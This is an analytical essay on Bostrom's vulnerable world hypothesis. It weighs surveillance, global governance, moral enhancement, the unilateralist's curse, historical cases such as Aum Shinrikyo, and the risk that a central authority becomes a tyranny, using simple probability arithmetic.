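Bostrom rejects several familiar safeguards as general solutions. Censorship can delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but other scientists can rediscover it. Restricting materials has worked fairly well for enriched uranium but would not work for a material as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not stop somebody who is willing to die. Greater caution might prevent an accident, but only if less cautious people did not go ahead with the same technology.

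### Could better motives make people safe?

Bostrom thinks that changing what people want would do little about the apocalyptic residual. He estimates that halving its size would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be. It might take thousands of attackers to devastate civilisation, or only one. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or about 8,000 people today, and that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The risk then depends on the logarithm of the number of attackers available, so halving 8,000 to 4,000 lowers it by only about 8 per cent (1 − log 4,000 / log 8,000). Removing most of the risk would require removing almost every such person in the world.

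Ordinary selfishness is also hard to overcome. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would help only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

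Changing motives looks more promising when a few governments control the dangerous technology. For example, the ability to strike first safely would be much less frightening if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu developed the idea of changing motives most fully in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and the near future, although they can now harm millions of strangers. Persson and Savulescu want better moral education but doubt that it will work quickly enough, so they also call for research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

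No such treatment exists, and some early candidates might make matters worse. In experiments that Carsten De Dreu and colleagues published in 2010, the hormone oxytocin made men more cooperative towards their own group but also more defensive towards rival groups, which would not help in a nuclear stand-off. Later researchers have questioned how reliable oxytocin's effects are.

A moral enhancement treatment that worked would still have to reach the most dangerous people. In a 2008 essay, Persson and Savulescu argued that a safe treatment should be compulsory, since those who need it most are least likely to volunteer. Some authority would then have to impose it in every country, including those that refused, so moral enhancement could not replace a central authority. Bostrom mentions the proposal only in a note, where he suggests that slightly kinder people might be more willing to support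 stronger institutions. A voluntary treatment could fill this more modest role.

### Policing individuals and governing states

Bostrom's answer to "easy nukes" is preventive policing. He describes an extreme form of it, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device hung around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" if it detects something suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments could misuse such a system.

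Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about 140 dollars a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He gives 140 dollars as a price at which the system would become affordable, and does not claim that it could be built for that price today. The total for 2019 would have been about 1.1 trillion dollars. That was below 1 per cent of world output only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, and about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

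Without such a system, frightened governments might do something cruder, such as locking up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attacking a city. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 prisoners could be innocent. Bostrom expects the public would support this policy after losing a few great cities.

Policing cannot prevent a safe first strike, because the government tempted to attack controls the police. Stronger policing might even make war more likely, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very effectively. A global authority could forbid every state to use the dangerous technology, then send inspectors or keep weapons of its own to deter cheating. It could also make every state do its share to limit a worse form of global warming.

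Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would need near-perfect preventive policing. A government that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else, even if it governed well otherwise. The world has survived exceptions to its nuclear controls, such as India and Pakistan, but it would not survive one here. Bostrom therefore concludes that somebody must be able to force every government to comply.

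Bostrom's two remedies, policing and global governance, are weakest against unforeseen accidents. By definition, even people who cooperate well would go ahead with a Type-0 technology, because they would misjudge the risk. A global authority could require more research first, but it could make the same mistake. Bostrom claims only that the two remedies together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

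### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Bostrom argues that it may be too late to act once somebody finds a black ball, though many people who accept the rest of his argument would still prefer to wait until then. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades without removing it, and international agreements take years even when the stakes are obvious. A surveillance system as reliable as the one he describes would also take many years to build, but there might be very little warning. A laboratory might publish a discovery, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions.

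Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. Governments could then activate it within hours, but so could a future dictator. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. The risk might be smaller if several independent bodies had to approve each use and officials saw only the information they needed. He also suggests that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being started in a panic.

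This reply is stronger for policing than for global governance. A government can install cameras and leave them off, but it is harder to see how states could create a world authority and keep it inactive. Before any emergency, they would have to agree on who commands it and what it may do, and the planners of 1946 could not settle these questions.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom argues that a civilisation would need mass surveillance if it is to have a general defence against black balls like "easy nukes". Readers often miss this condition and take the paper as a call for mass surveillance. Futurism, for example, reported that Bostrom argues such surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology.

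Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, such as the danger of tyranny, because he thinks people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. In the five-step argument for centralisation, he supports a conditional form of the fourth step (that only centralisation can close the gap) and leaves the fifth open.

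Global governance in Bostrom's sense need only be able to settle disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. It does not require a world government, and states could keep control of trade, taxes and most other matters. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could settle these disputes if it were strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency, even by means that are not fully legitimate. His conclusion is therefore easier to satisfy than Einstein's plan for government by consent.

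For the near future, Bostrom suggests ordinary measures. He would screen staff in certain biological laboratories, track dangerous equipment, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order rather than let anyone buy a machine that makes it. He recommends these as partial protections that might last only for a time.

### Does invention resemble an urn?

The danger of an invention depends on what else exists, although the urn suggests that each invention has a fixed colour. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of fire, which is much easier to deal with where people have fire-resistant materials, firefighters and suitable laws. A virus may cause a pandemic in one population and hardly spread in another that is already immune. A black ball could therefore turn grey if people made the right preparations before drawing it.

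Bostrom concedes that his urn metaphor is too simple. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their colours, that elastic bands link some of them, and that many people are reaching in at once. The clues weaken his argument, since people who can recognise some dangers in advance can avoid them without policing everyone, but one careful researcher can't stop all the others from drawing, which strengthens it.

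Milan Ćirković relies on the clues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous ones and steer away from them. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. But they lack a mechanic's experience of past failures, because nobody has seen a civilisation that drew a black ball.

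A good map would also help anyone who wanted to cause harm. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor once told the writer John McPhee that a crude nuclear bomb could be made very simply, but refused to say how. According to Nielsen, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview, and knowing that a simple design existed was enough to start him looking for one. He worked out a design, though he had no plutonium.

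Nielsen also imagines a planet where a map would probably miss the danger. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and vast deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fires do not normally start there, so the inhabitants have no reason to fear them. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once somebody learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one fire might spread across the deserts. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet may not be possible, but it illustrates how a danger can be trivial to unleash and still seem absurd until people understand the science.

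Some people argue that such simple disasters must be impossible on Earth, because otherwise they would have happened by chance long ago. Nielsen replies that random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, whereas a scientist who understands a material can search for the dangerous ones.

Technologies that are not dangerous alone can also become dangerous together. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), replaces the urn with a robot exploring a landscape for rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to drawing a black ball, but it may also dig so much that the ground collapses. He suggests that if technology develops indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will almost certainly come.

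In his simplest model, a system needs all its parts to work, and the parts fail independently. If part *i* fails with probability Fᵢ, the whole system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with fifty parts has about a 39 per cent chance. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals may now depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. Companies may not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had closed.

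Manheim's hypothesis rests on several demanding assumptions, and he says it would fail if some of them proved false. Efficiency must keep taking priority over resilience in at least one vital system, such as farming. Society must not become so rich that spare capacity costs almost nothing, and weaknesses must stay hard to find. A collapse also requires that people cannot return to older methods, and that one failure sets off others or many systems share a weak point. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted factories and shipping around the world, but most supply chains adapted within a few years. Manheim could answer that moderate shocks are part of the problem, because companies repair the weakness they just noticed and then build something more complicated on top of it.

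If he is right, preventive policing would not help, since nobody in his scenario intends harm or does anything a police officer would recognise as a crime. One of Bostrom's two remedies would therefore not apply, which seriously qualifies the idea of a general solution. He agrees with Bostrom that global governance and limits on technology could reduce the risk, but he would prioritise investing in resilient technologies.

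### Does there have to be a general solution?

Bostrom shows that several measures cannot deal with every possible black ball, but they might still deal with the ones that actually exist. For example, if the only real danger in the next century were a germ that people could make with one type of machine, governments could control that machine. People who can't know which danger is coming have a reason to want a general defence, but they may reasonably choose several specific ones if the general defence's drawbacks are too great.

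Bostrom also tests most of the alternatives separately. Censorship, limits on access to materials and screening of laboratory staff each fail in some scenario, but together they might delay an attack long enough for doctors to prepare a vaccine. Bostrom can fairly reply that no such combination would have saved the world of "easy nukes".

Even very effective policing could fail in the worst cases. Suppose that each of the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual makes one attempt, and that surveillance stops 99.99 per cent of attempts, so that 0.8 succeed on average. If each success destroys one city, civilisation survives. If each success releases a germ that kills billions, the chance of devastation is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰). There may therefore be no general solution to the scenario in which Bostrom's argument for universal policing is strongest.

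Ćirković adds that the size of the apocalyptic residual is not fixed, because totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, so heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are. On the assumptions Bostrom uses when he considers halving the residual, doubling it to 16,000 would increase the risk by only about 8 per cent, so the effect would have to be very large to defeat the case for surveillance by itself.

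Nielsen accepts that surveillance might be necessary but questions whether it has to be oppressive. He would like researchers to look for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans and come with very strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He observes that most past systems had little outside oversight and served the regime that ran them, which encourages him because it leaves many obvious improvements to try. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, and has apparently done much less harm with it. But a system that could stop every plot would need the power of arrest, which Apple lacks, and could not let people opt out as Apple's customers can by buying another phone.

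### How much follows from a small probability?

Bostrom writes that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Even a small probability could therefore be a strong reason for both. If the probability is 1 per cent and devastation would kill 1.2 billion people, a perfect remedy would save 12 million lives on average.

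That figure assumes that the remedy works, that the danger appears while the remedy still exists, and that people would not have found another solution in time. If each assumption has a one in two chance of being true, the average saving falls to 1.5 million lives. This is still a large number, but a 1 per cent chance that a central authority would itself cause a disaster of the same size would cause 12 million deaths on average, which would outweigh the benefit.

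Nobody knows how to estimate the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nielsen notes that it cannot be tested in the usual way because it covers all future technologies, though past surprises such as nuclear weapons can make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity will almost certainly never acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He believed this for most of his life, but now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that basic research should stay completely open forever. The two hypotheses could both be true if some future technology were almost certain to kill 2 billion people but very unlikely to end civilisation.

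Bostrom's hypothesis also gives no date for the first black ball. If one is likely within 20 years, governments would have to start building defences almost at once. If it is 500 years away, the hypothesis could still be true, but a surveillance system built now would have to stay effective and in trustworthy hands all that time before anyone needed it.

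## When does having fewer controllers lower the risk?

Centralising control over a dangerous technology lowers the total risk only if it removes more risk than the central authority adds. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show which assumptions determine whether it does. Their inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

Suppose N actors control a weapon, and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to Np when p is small. Ten actors at 0.1 per cent each create a risk of about 1 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a century.

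If nine of the ten actors gave up the weapon and nothing else changed, the risk over a century would fall to about 9.5 per cent. Defences that stopped nine attempts in ten would have the same effect, even if all ten actors kept the weapon.

Counting actors can be misleading, because some are more dangerous than others. Suppose one actor has a 0.91 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and nine others have a 0.01 per cent chance each, for a total of about 1 per cent. Disarming the nine safer actors reduces the total only to 0.91 per cent, while disarming the dangerous one reduces it to 0.09 per cent. Voluntary agreements tend to disarm the safer actors, since cautious governments are the most willing to sign.

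The probability p may also change with the number of actors. If ten nuclear powers became two, and the two grew so afraid of each other that each now had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war, the total risk would still be about 1 per cent.

### Adding the authority's own risk

Under centralisation, the yearly risk is roughly

q + t + ℓNp

Here q is the chance that the central authority causes a catastrophe, by accident or misjudgment, and t is the chance that it turns into a lasting tyranny. The share of the old risk that escapes the authority's control is ℓ. For example, a state might hide some of its weapons.

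The table compares four arrangements, with all figures in per cent per year. The assumptions are that one-fifth of the old risk remains under a strong central authority, and that half remains under an agency that controls a single technology.

| Arrangement | q | t | ℓNp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent actors | – | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strong authority, low risk of tyranny | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
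| Strong authority, high risk of tyranny | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Agency for one technology | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The strong authority lowers the overall risk if t is 0.3 per cent, leaves it unchanged at 0.7 per cent and raises it at 0.8 per cent. The agency leaves far more of the old risk in place, but it does as well as the strong authority does when t is 0.3 per cent, because it has too little power to become much of a tyranny.

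Nobody can measure t well enough to say whether it is above or below 0.7 per cent. No world authority has ever existed, and even a century of experience with one would not settle the question. The chance of a century without tyranny is about 74 per cent if t is 0.3 per cent and about 45 per cent if t is 0.8 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two values of t equally likely would be only about 62 per cent confident in the lower one after a century without tyranny.

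Adding t to the other terms also assumes that lasting tyranny and devastation are equally bad. People who agree on every probability could disagree about this, and therefore about centralisation. If tyranny is only half as bad as devastation, perhaps because most people survive it and their descendants may one day escape, the authority with the high risk of tyranny scores 0.7 and does better than the ten independent actors. If tyranny is three times as bad, perhaps because people recover from devastation but never from tyranny, even the authority with the low risk scores 1.2 and does worse than the ten actors.

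Better defences weaken the case for an authority. If they cut the original risk from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, an authority with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing its own catastrophe would be no improvement, even if it could never become a tyranny. The authority might still help if the defences also protected people from its mistakes.

### Weapons that anyone could make

When only states can make a weapon, a central authority can reduce the number of controllers by disarming states. If anyone could make the weapon from ordinary materials, the authority can only try to catch people before they act, so the result depends mainly on ℓ.

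If the apocalyptic residual is again 8,000 people, each making one attempt, an authority that missed only 0.1 per cent of attempts would let eight succeed. To limit the chance of any success to 1 per cent, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos used a model of this kind to examine whether widely available biotechnology could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. He assumed that E people, groups or states each have a probability P of ending civilisation in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), which extends the earlier formula over time. Half of all civilisations with the same E and P would end within about 0.7/(EP) years.

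To estimate how many people might one day have this ability, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering organisms, but thought that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those people had a one in ten million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the risk would reach 1 per cent after about ten years and 50 per cent after about 700.

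A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), raised the yearly probability per person to one in a million. The median survival time is then 231 years with 3,000 capable people, 23 years with 30,000 and less than four years with 180,000. A single very dangerous person can matter more than all the others. Sotos calculated that with 2,755 capable people, his figure for the number of billionaires in the world, the median would be 251 years at one in a million each, but about four years if one of them had a 15 per cent chance of acting each year.

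The number of capable people has some basis in data, but the one-in-a-million probability is a guess. If all 180,000 authors had been able to end civilisation since the end of 2015, and each had that probability of doing so, the chance of surviving until now would have been about 14 per cent. Sotos did not claim that they all had the ability. The calculation suggests that either the ability is still rare or the people who have it are much less dangerous than he assumed. Both could change if the techniques became easy. People who spend years training as biologists may be unusually unlikely to want a massacre, but the people able to use easier techniques would be more like the general population.

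The expected time to disaster also depends heavily on whether the disaster is extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Sotos generalised an earlier model by J. Cooper, in which 10 billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. Cooper found that extinction would take 8,000 years on average. But on those figures people would launch about 1,000 attacks in the first year, which would end civilisation almost at once. The population would presumably fall until so few attackers remained that births could make up for the deaths, at perhaps a few hundred thousand people.

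### Intent and ability in Aum Shinrikyo

The probability that a person causes a catastrophe depends on how likely they are to try and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a good test of how likely an attempt is to succeed, because it did try. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

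Most of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme comes from a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who interviewed members on death row and elsewhere. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the findings. In 1990 members drove trucks past the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, spraying a yellow liquid that they believed contained botulinum toxin. They made an estimated 450 tonnes of it. The liquid did not harm the mice they tested it on, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it did not fall ill. In 1993 they sprayed tonnes of anthrax slurry from the roof of a building, but they had grown a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease in people.

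The head of the programme had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect did make the nerve gas sarin, and killed 20 people with it in two attacks. Some scholars doubt that chemistry is so different. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of the debate over synthetic biology, cites an argument that people need hands-on knowledge even to use a bread machine with an instruction manual. If chemistry also takes hands-on knowledge, the sarin attacks suggest that a determined group can acquire it.

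*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts by Aum to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. These failures were not independent, because Aum probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium and so repeated the same mistake in each attack. The record is closer to two failures, one for each bacterium, than to ten. Ten independent failures would be fairly strong evidence that success is unlikely, since a group with a 26 per cent chance of success each time would fail ten times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Two failures are weaker evidence, and a group that obtained the right strain might do much better.

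Even a successful attack would not have ended civilisation, because neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin normally spreads from person to person. A contagious germ would spread without Aum's defective sprayers. According to Kyle Olson's 1999 article *Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara led 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire in 1993, hoping to bring back samples of one such germ, the Ebola virus.

Aum's history also offers some evidence that even weak policing can interrupt a weapons programme. Officers collected samples of the anthrax slurry after neighbours complained of the smell, but did not have them tested until after the subway attack of 1995. Yet when police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the sect feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. It did not resume its biological work until 1992. An authority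 may therefore prevent more attacks than it detects, at least among people who fear arrest.

People with both the intent and the ability may also work for the authority itself. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies only one successful attack with a highly dangerous germ, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Investigators blamed a government biodefence researcher, who died before any trial. Closing most of the world's laboratories would leave fewer people with access to dangerous germs, but it would not stop an attacker with clearance to work in one of the remaining laboratories. In the formula, that risk belongs in q.

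These cases are too few to give a value for p, but they show that the number of people who want to cause mass death can be a very poor estimate of the number who could. Bleek draws a cautious conclusion from Aum, because the group failed as much because of bungling as because of the difficulty of biological weapons, and the next group may be more competent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many controllers can be dangerous even when all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Each judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. The person who most overestimates the benefits decides for all of them.

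Suppose an act is harmful, and each of ten actors has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a single actor, the chance would be 5 per cent.

In the paper's more general model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act, V, plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is below x. If V is negative, the chance that a given actor wrongly thinks the act worthwhile is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N actors does is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of this mistake. With four actors, the chance that at least one acts is about one half.

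One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few European rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other settlers could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and other people's caution did not prevent the damage.

The curse is a reason not to let each actor simply follow its own judgement, but centralisation is only one way to avoid that. The actors could hold a majority vote, or use an arbitrary rule, such as height, to choose one of them to decide. They could also become more cautious without consulting anyone. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates the action's value to be above zero, but each of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should require about 1. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974, when they paused recombinant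 DNA research until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at a conference the following year.

These remedies work only if the actors cooperate. A voluntary pause would not have stopped Aum, and one government could ignore a vote by the others. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws does not help either when those laws differ, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone. Preventing an act that would harm the whole world may require a body above states that can enforce restraint.

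### When a single body errs

A single decision-maker avoids the curse but loses the protection of several independent judgments. Suppose the ten actors vote, and the harmful act goes ahead only if at least six approve. If each still has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 3 in a million. A central authority that relied on one equally reliable expert would be wrong 5 per cent of the time.

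Independent actors are also useful when the right decision is to act. If a technology has a hidden defect and each laboratory studying it has an even chance of missing it, one official laboratory would miss it half the time, but ten independent laboratories would all miss it only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). This benefit disappears if publishing a warning requires everyone's permission, because the unilateralist's curse then works in reverse. If each of ten actors has a veto and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good proposal, they will block it about 40 per cent of the time.

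Bostrom and colleagues raise a related objection to their own principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the United States was doing in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have opposed the leak, so a secret vote among them would have kept the public ignorant. Bostrom and colleagues said it was not clear that more conformity would have improved history, and suggested that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did harm. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* overstates this as a concession that history does not support their case.

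Whether it is better to let people act alone depends on how much harm follows when someone acts wrongly and when nobody acts at all. People should be free to publish articles because others can answer a misguided one, and readers lose a great deal if nobody publishes a true one. But a rule that let every laboratory release a contagious germ if it saw fit would be reckless, even if most laboratories had excellent judgment, because nobody can recall a germ after its release.

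### Shared errors

The calculations for the ten actors assume that their mistakes are independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty study, they will be wrong together. The chance that at least one of them commits the harmful act is then 5 per cent instead of 40, so having many actors is no longer especially dangerous. But a majority vote is also wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 3 times in a million, so it no longer offers any protection.

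Real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a mistake common to all ten actors, and each actor's separate mistakes bring its total chance of error to 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of them mistakenly goes ahead is about 13.5 per cent, and the chance that a majority is wrong is about 4 per cent. Letting each actor decide is still more dangerous than voting, but voting has lost most of its advantage over a single decision-maker.

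Having fewer controllers lowers the risk of catastrophe less when the same causes would lead all of them to war. If ten actors each have a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, but would all go to war in the same crises and at no other time, their combined risk is 0.1 per cent a year, rather than the roughly 1 per cent it would be if their risks were independent. Removing nine of them would then hardly lower the risk.

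The long-run estimate of risk is also lower when all the actors share the same probability of causing a catastrophe but that probability is uncertain. Sotos presents his survival times as the best case for any given average probability. That is correct if some people are more dangerous than others and the average is known. But suppose it is equally likely that all ten actors have a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent each or that none of them poses any risk. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 43 per cent instead of 63, because there is a 50 per cent chance that no danger exists.

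A central authority could try to recover the benefits of independent judgment by consulting ten panels of experts before it acts. It would gain little if it chose all the experts, gave them the same secret report and decided whose careers would advance.

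## Could a central authority be a greater danger than the one it removes?

Critics of central control fear that the authority would become a tyranny, that its victims would have nowhere to go, that people would fight over who runs it, that nobody could correct its mistakes, and that its leaders would exploit the emergency that brought them to power. All five objections apply to a world government. Some also apply to an agency that controls one technology, though usually in a milder form.

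### Would a world state become a despotism?

Immanuel Kant regarded a world republic as the ideal end of history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), but he feared a world state in practice. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay, he argued that separate states, even if they may go to war, are better than one power that absorbs the rest. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become "a soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free states that would keep the peace by balancing one another.

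Scholars disagree about why Kant objected to a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating one by force, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that Kant knew most states had violent origins and did not consider them all despotic for that reason. On Fang's reading, Kant believed that all supreme power tends towards despotism and that public debate restrains it. Debate would be weaker in a world state, because its affairs would be too remote for most people to follow. Its ruler would also have less reason to tolerate debate, because he would have no rivals. A king with rivals must allow his subjects some freedom, or his economy will fall behind and weaken his army.

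Size alone does not seem to produce despotism. India has more than 1.4 billion people and 22 officially recognised languages, and still changes its government through elections. Equatorial Guinea had only about 300,000 people in the 1970s but one of the cruellest dictatorships of the time, and perhaps a third of the population fled. The argument about rivals is harder to test because every state has had them. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, denies that a world government would have to be tyrannical. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, points out that predictions of tyranny depend on factual assumptions about politics that philosophical argument alone cannot settle.

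George Orwell expected despotism for a different reason, the cost of weapons. His October 1945 article *You and the Atom Bomb* argued that expensive weapons favour despotism, while cheap ones give ordinary people a chance. Muskets, which almost any country could make, had helped the American and French revolutions succeed. He thought only three or four countries could make atomic bombs, and predicted that two or three super-states would divide the world, tacitly agree not to bomb one another, and use the threat against everyone else. He thought an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity" might be more likely than general destruction.

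Orwell was right that the nuclear powers would avoid bombing one another, but wrong that subject peoples would be unable to revolt successfully. Most European colonies became independent within thirty years, and fighters in Vietnam and Afghanistan outlasted nuclear superpowers. But the Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and the United States armed the Afghans. Rebels against a world government would have no rival power to supply them.

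Orwell's rule is also a problem for opponents of centralisation, because a weapon that lets ordinary people resist a tyrant may also let one of them destroy a city. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state, but might also have returned people to barbarism.

### How long could a tyranny last?

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what would make a tyranny permanent. He is concerned with totalitarian regimes, which control the economy, the media and the police to try to remake their people, whereas ordinary dictatorships mostly want to stay in power.

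Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though their policies starved millions. Their successors then relaxed the system. Caplan concludes that succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could isolate itself, as communist Albania did, but without foreign ideas it would gradually become too weak to defend itself.

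The officials of a totalitarian world state would have no freer country to compare it with, and the state could stagnate for centuries without another country overtaking it. Caplan worries less about better surveillance, since Stalin managed without it, than about technologies that could keep secret sceptics from becoming leaders, such as brain scans and genetic tests, or that could keep one leader alive indefinitely.

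Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent, though he admits this is a guess. He lowers the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at 20 per cent at most, since a quarter of anything higher would exceed 5 per cent.

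His figure of 25 per cent does only limited damage to the case for a world state. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it is about 0.03 per cent a year. If the world state existed for only 200 of those years, it would be about 0.14 per cent a year. In the earlier illustration, the strong authority reduced the yearly risk of devastation from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Adding the 0.14 per cent risk of tyranny brings the total to 0.44 per cent, so the authority would still be worthwhile unless tyranny were about five times as bad as devastation.

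Caplan could reply that a central authority would be the greater danger. He suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and his estimate of the risk leaves out tyrannies that last only a few centuries. He also suspects that people overstate the dangers a world government would remove. He thinks a main lesson of totalitarian history is that people underrate moderation and inaction.

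Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than the present system does. For instance, it could stop an aggressive state before it conquered the others. Caplan answered that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy, so a democratic beginning would not protect people if the government later decayed.

North Korea suggests that the outside world is a weaker safeguard than Caplan thinks. The Kim family has passed down power twice, in 1994 and 2011, while South Korea became a rich democracy. If a totalitarian regime can manage successions under those conditions, a world state could presumably do so more easily.

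### What would people lose without an outside?

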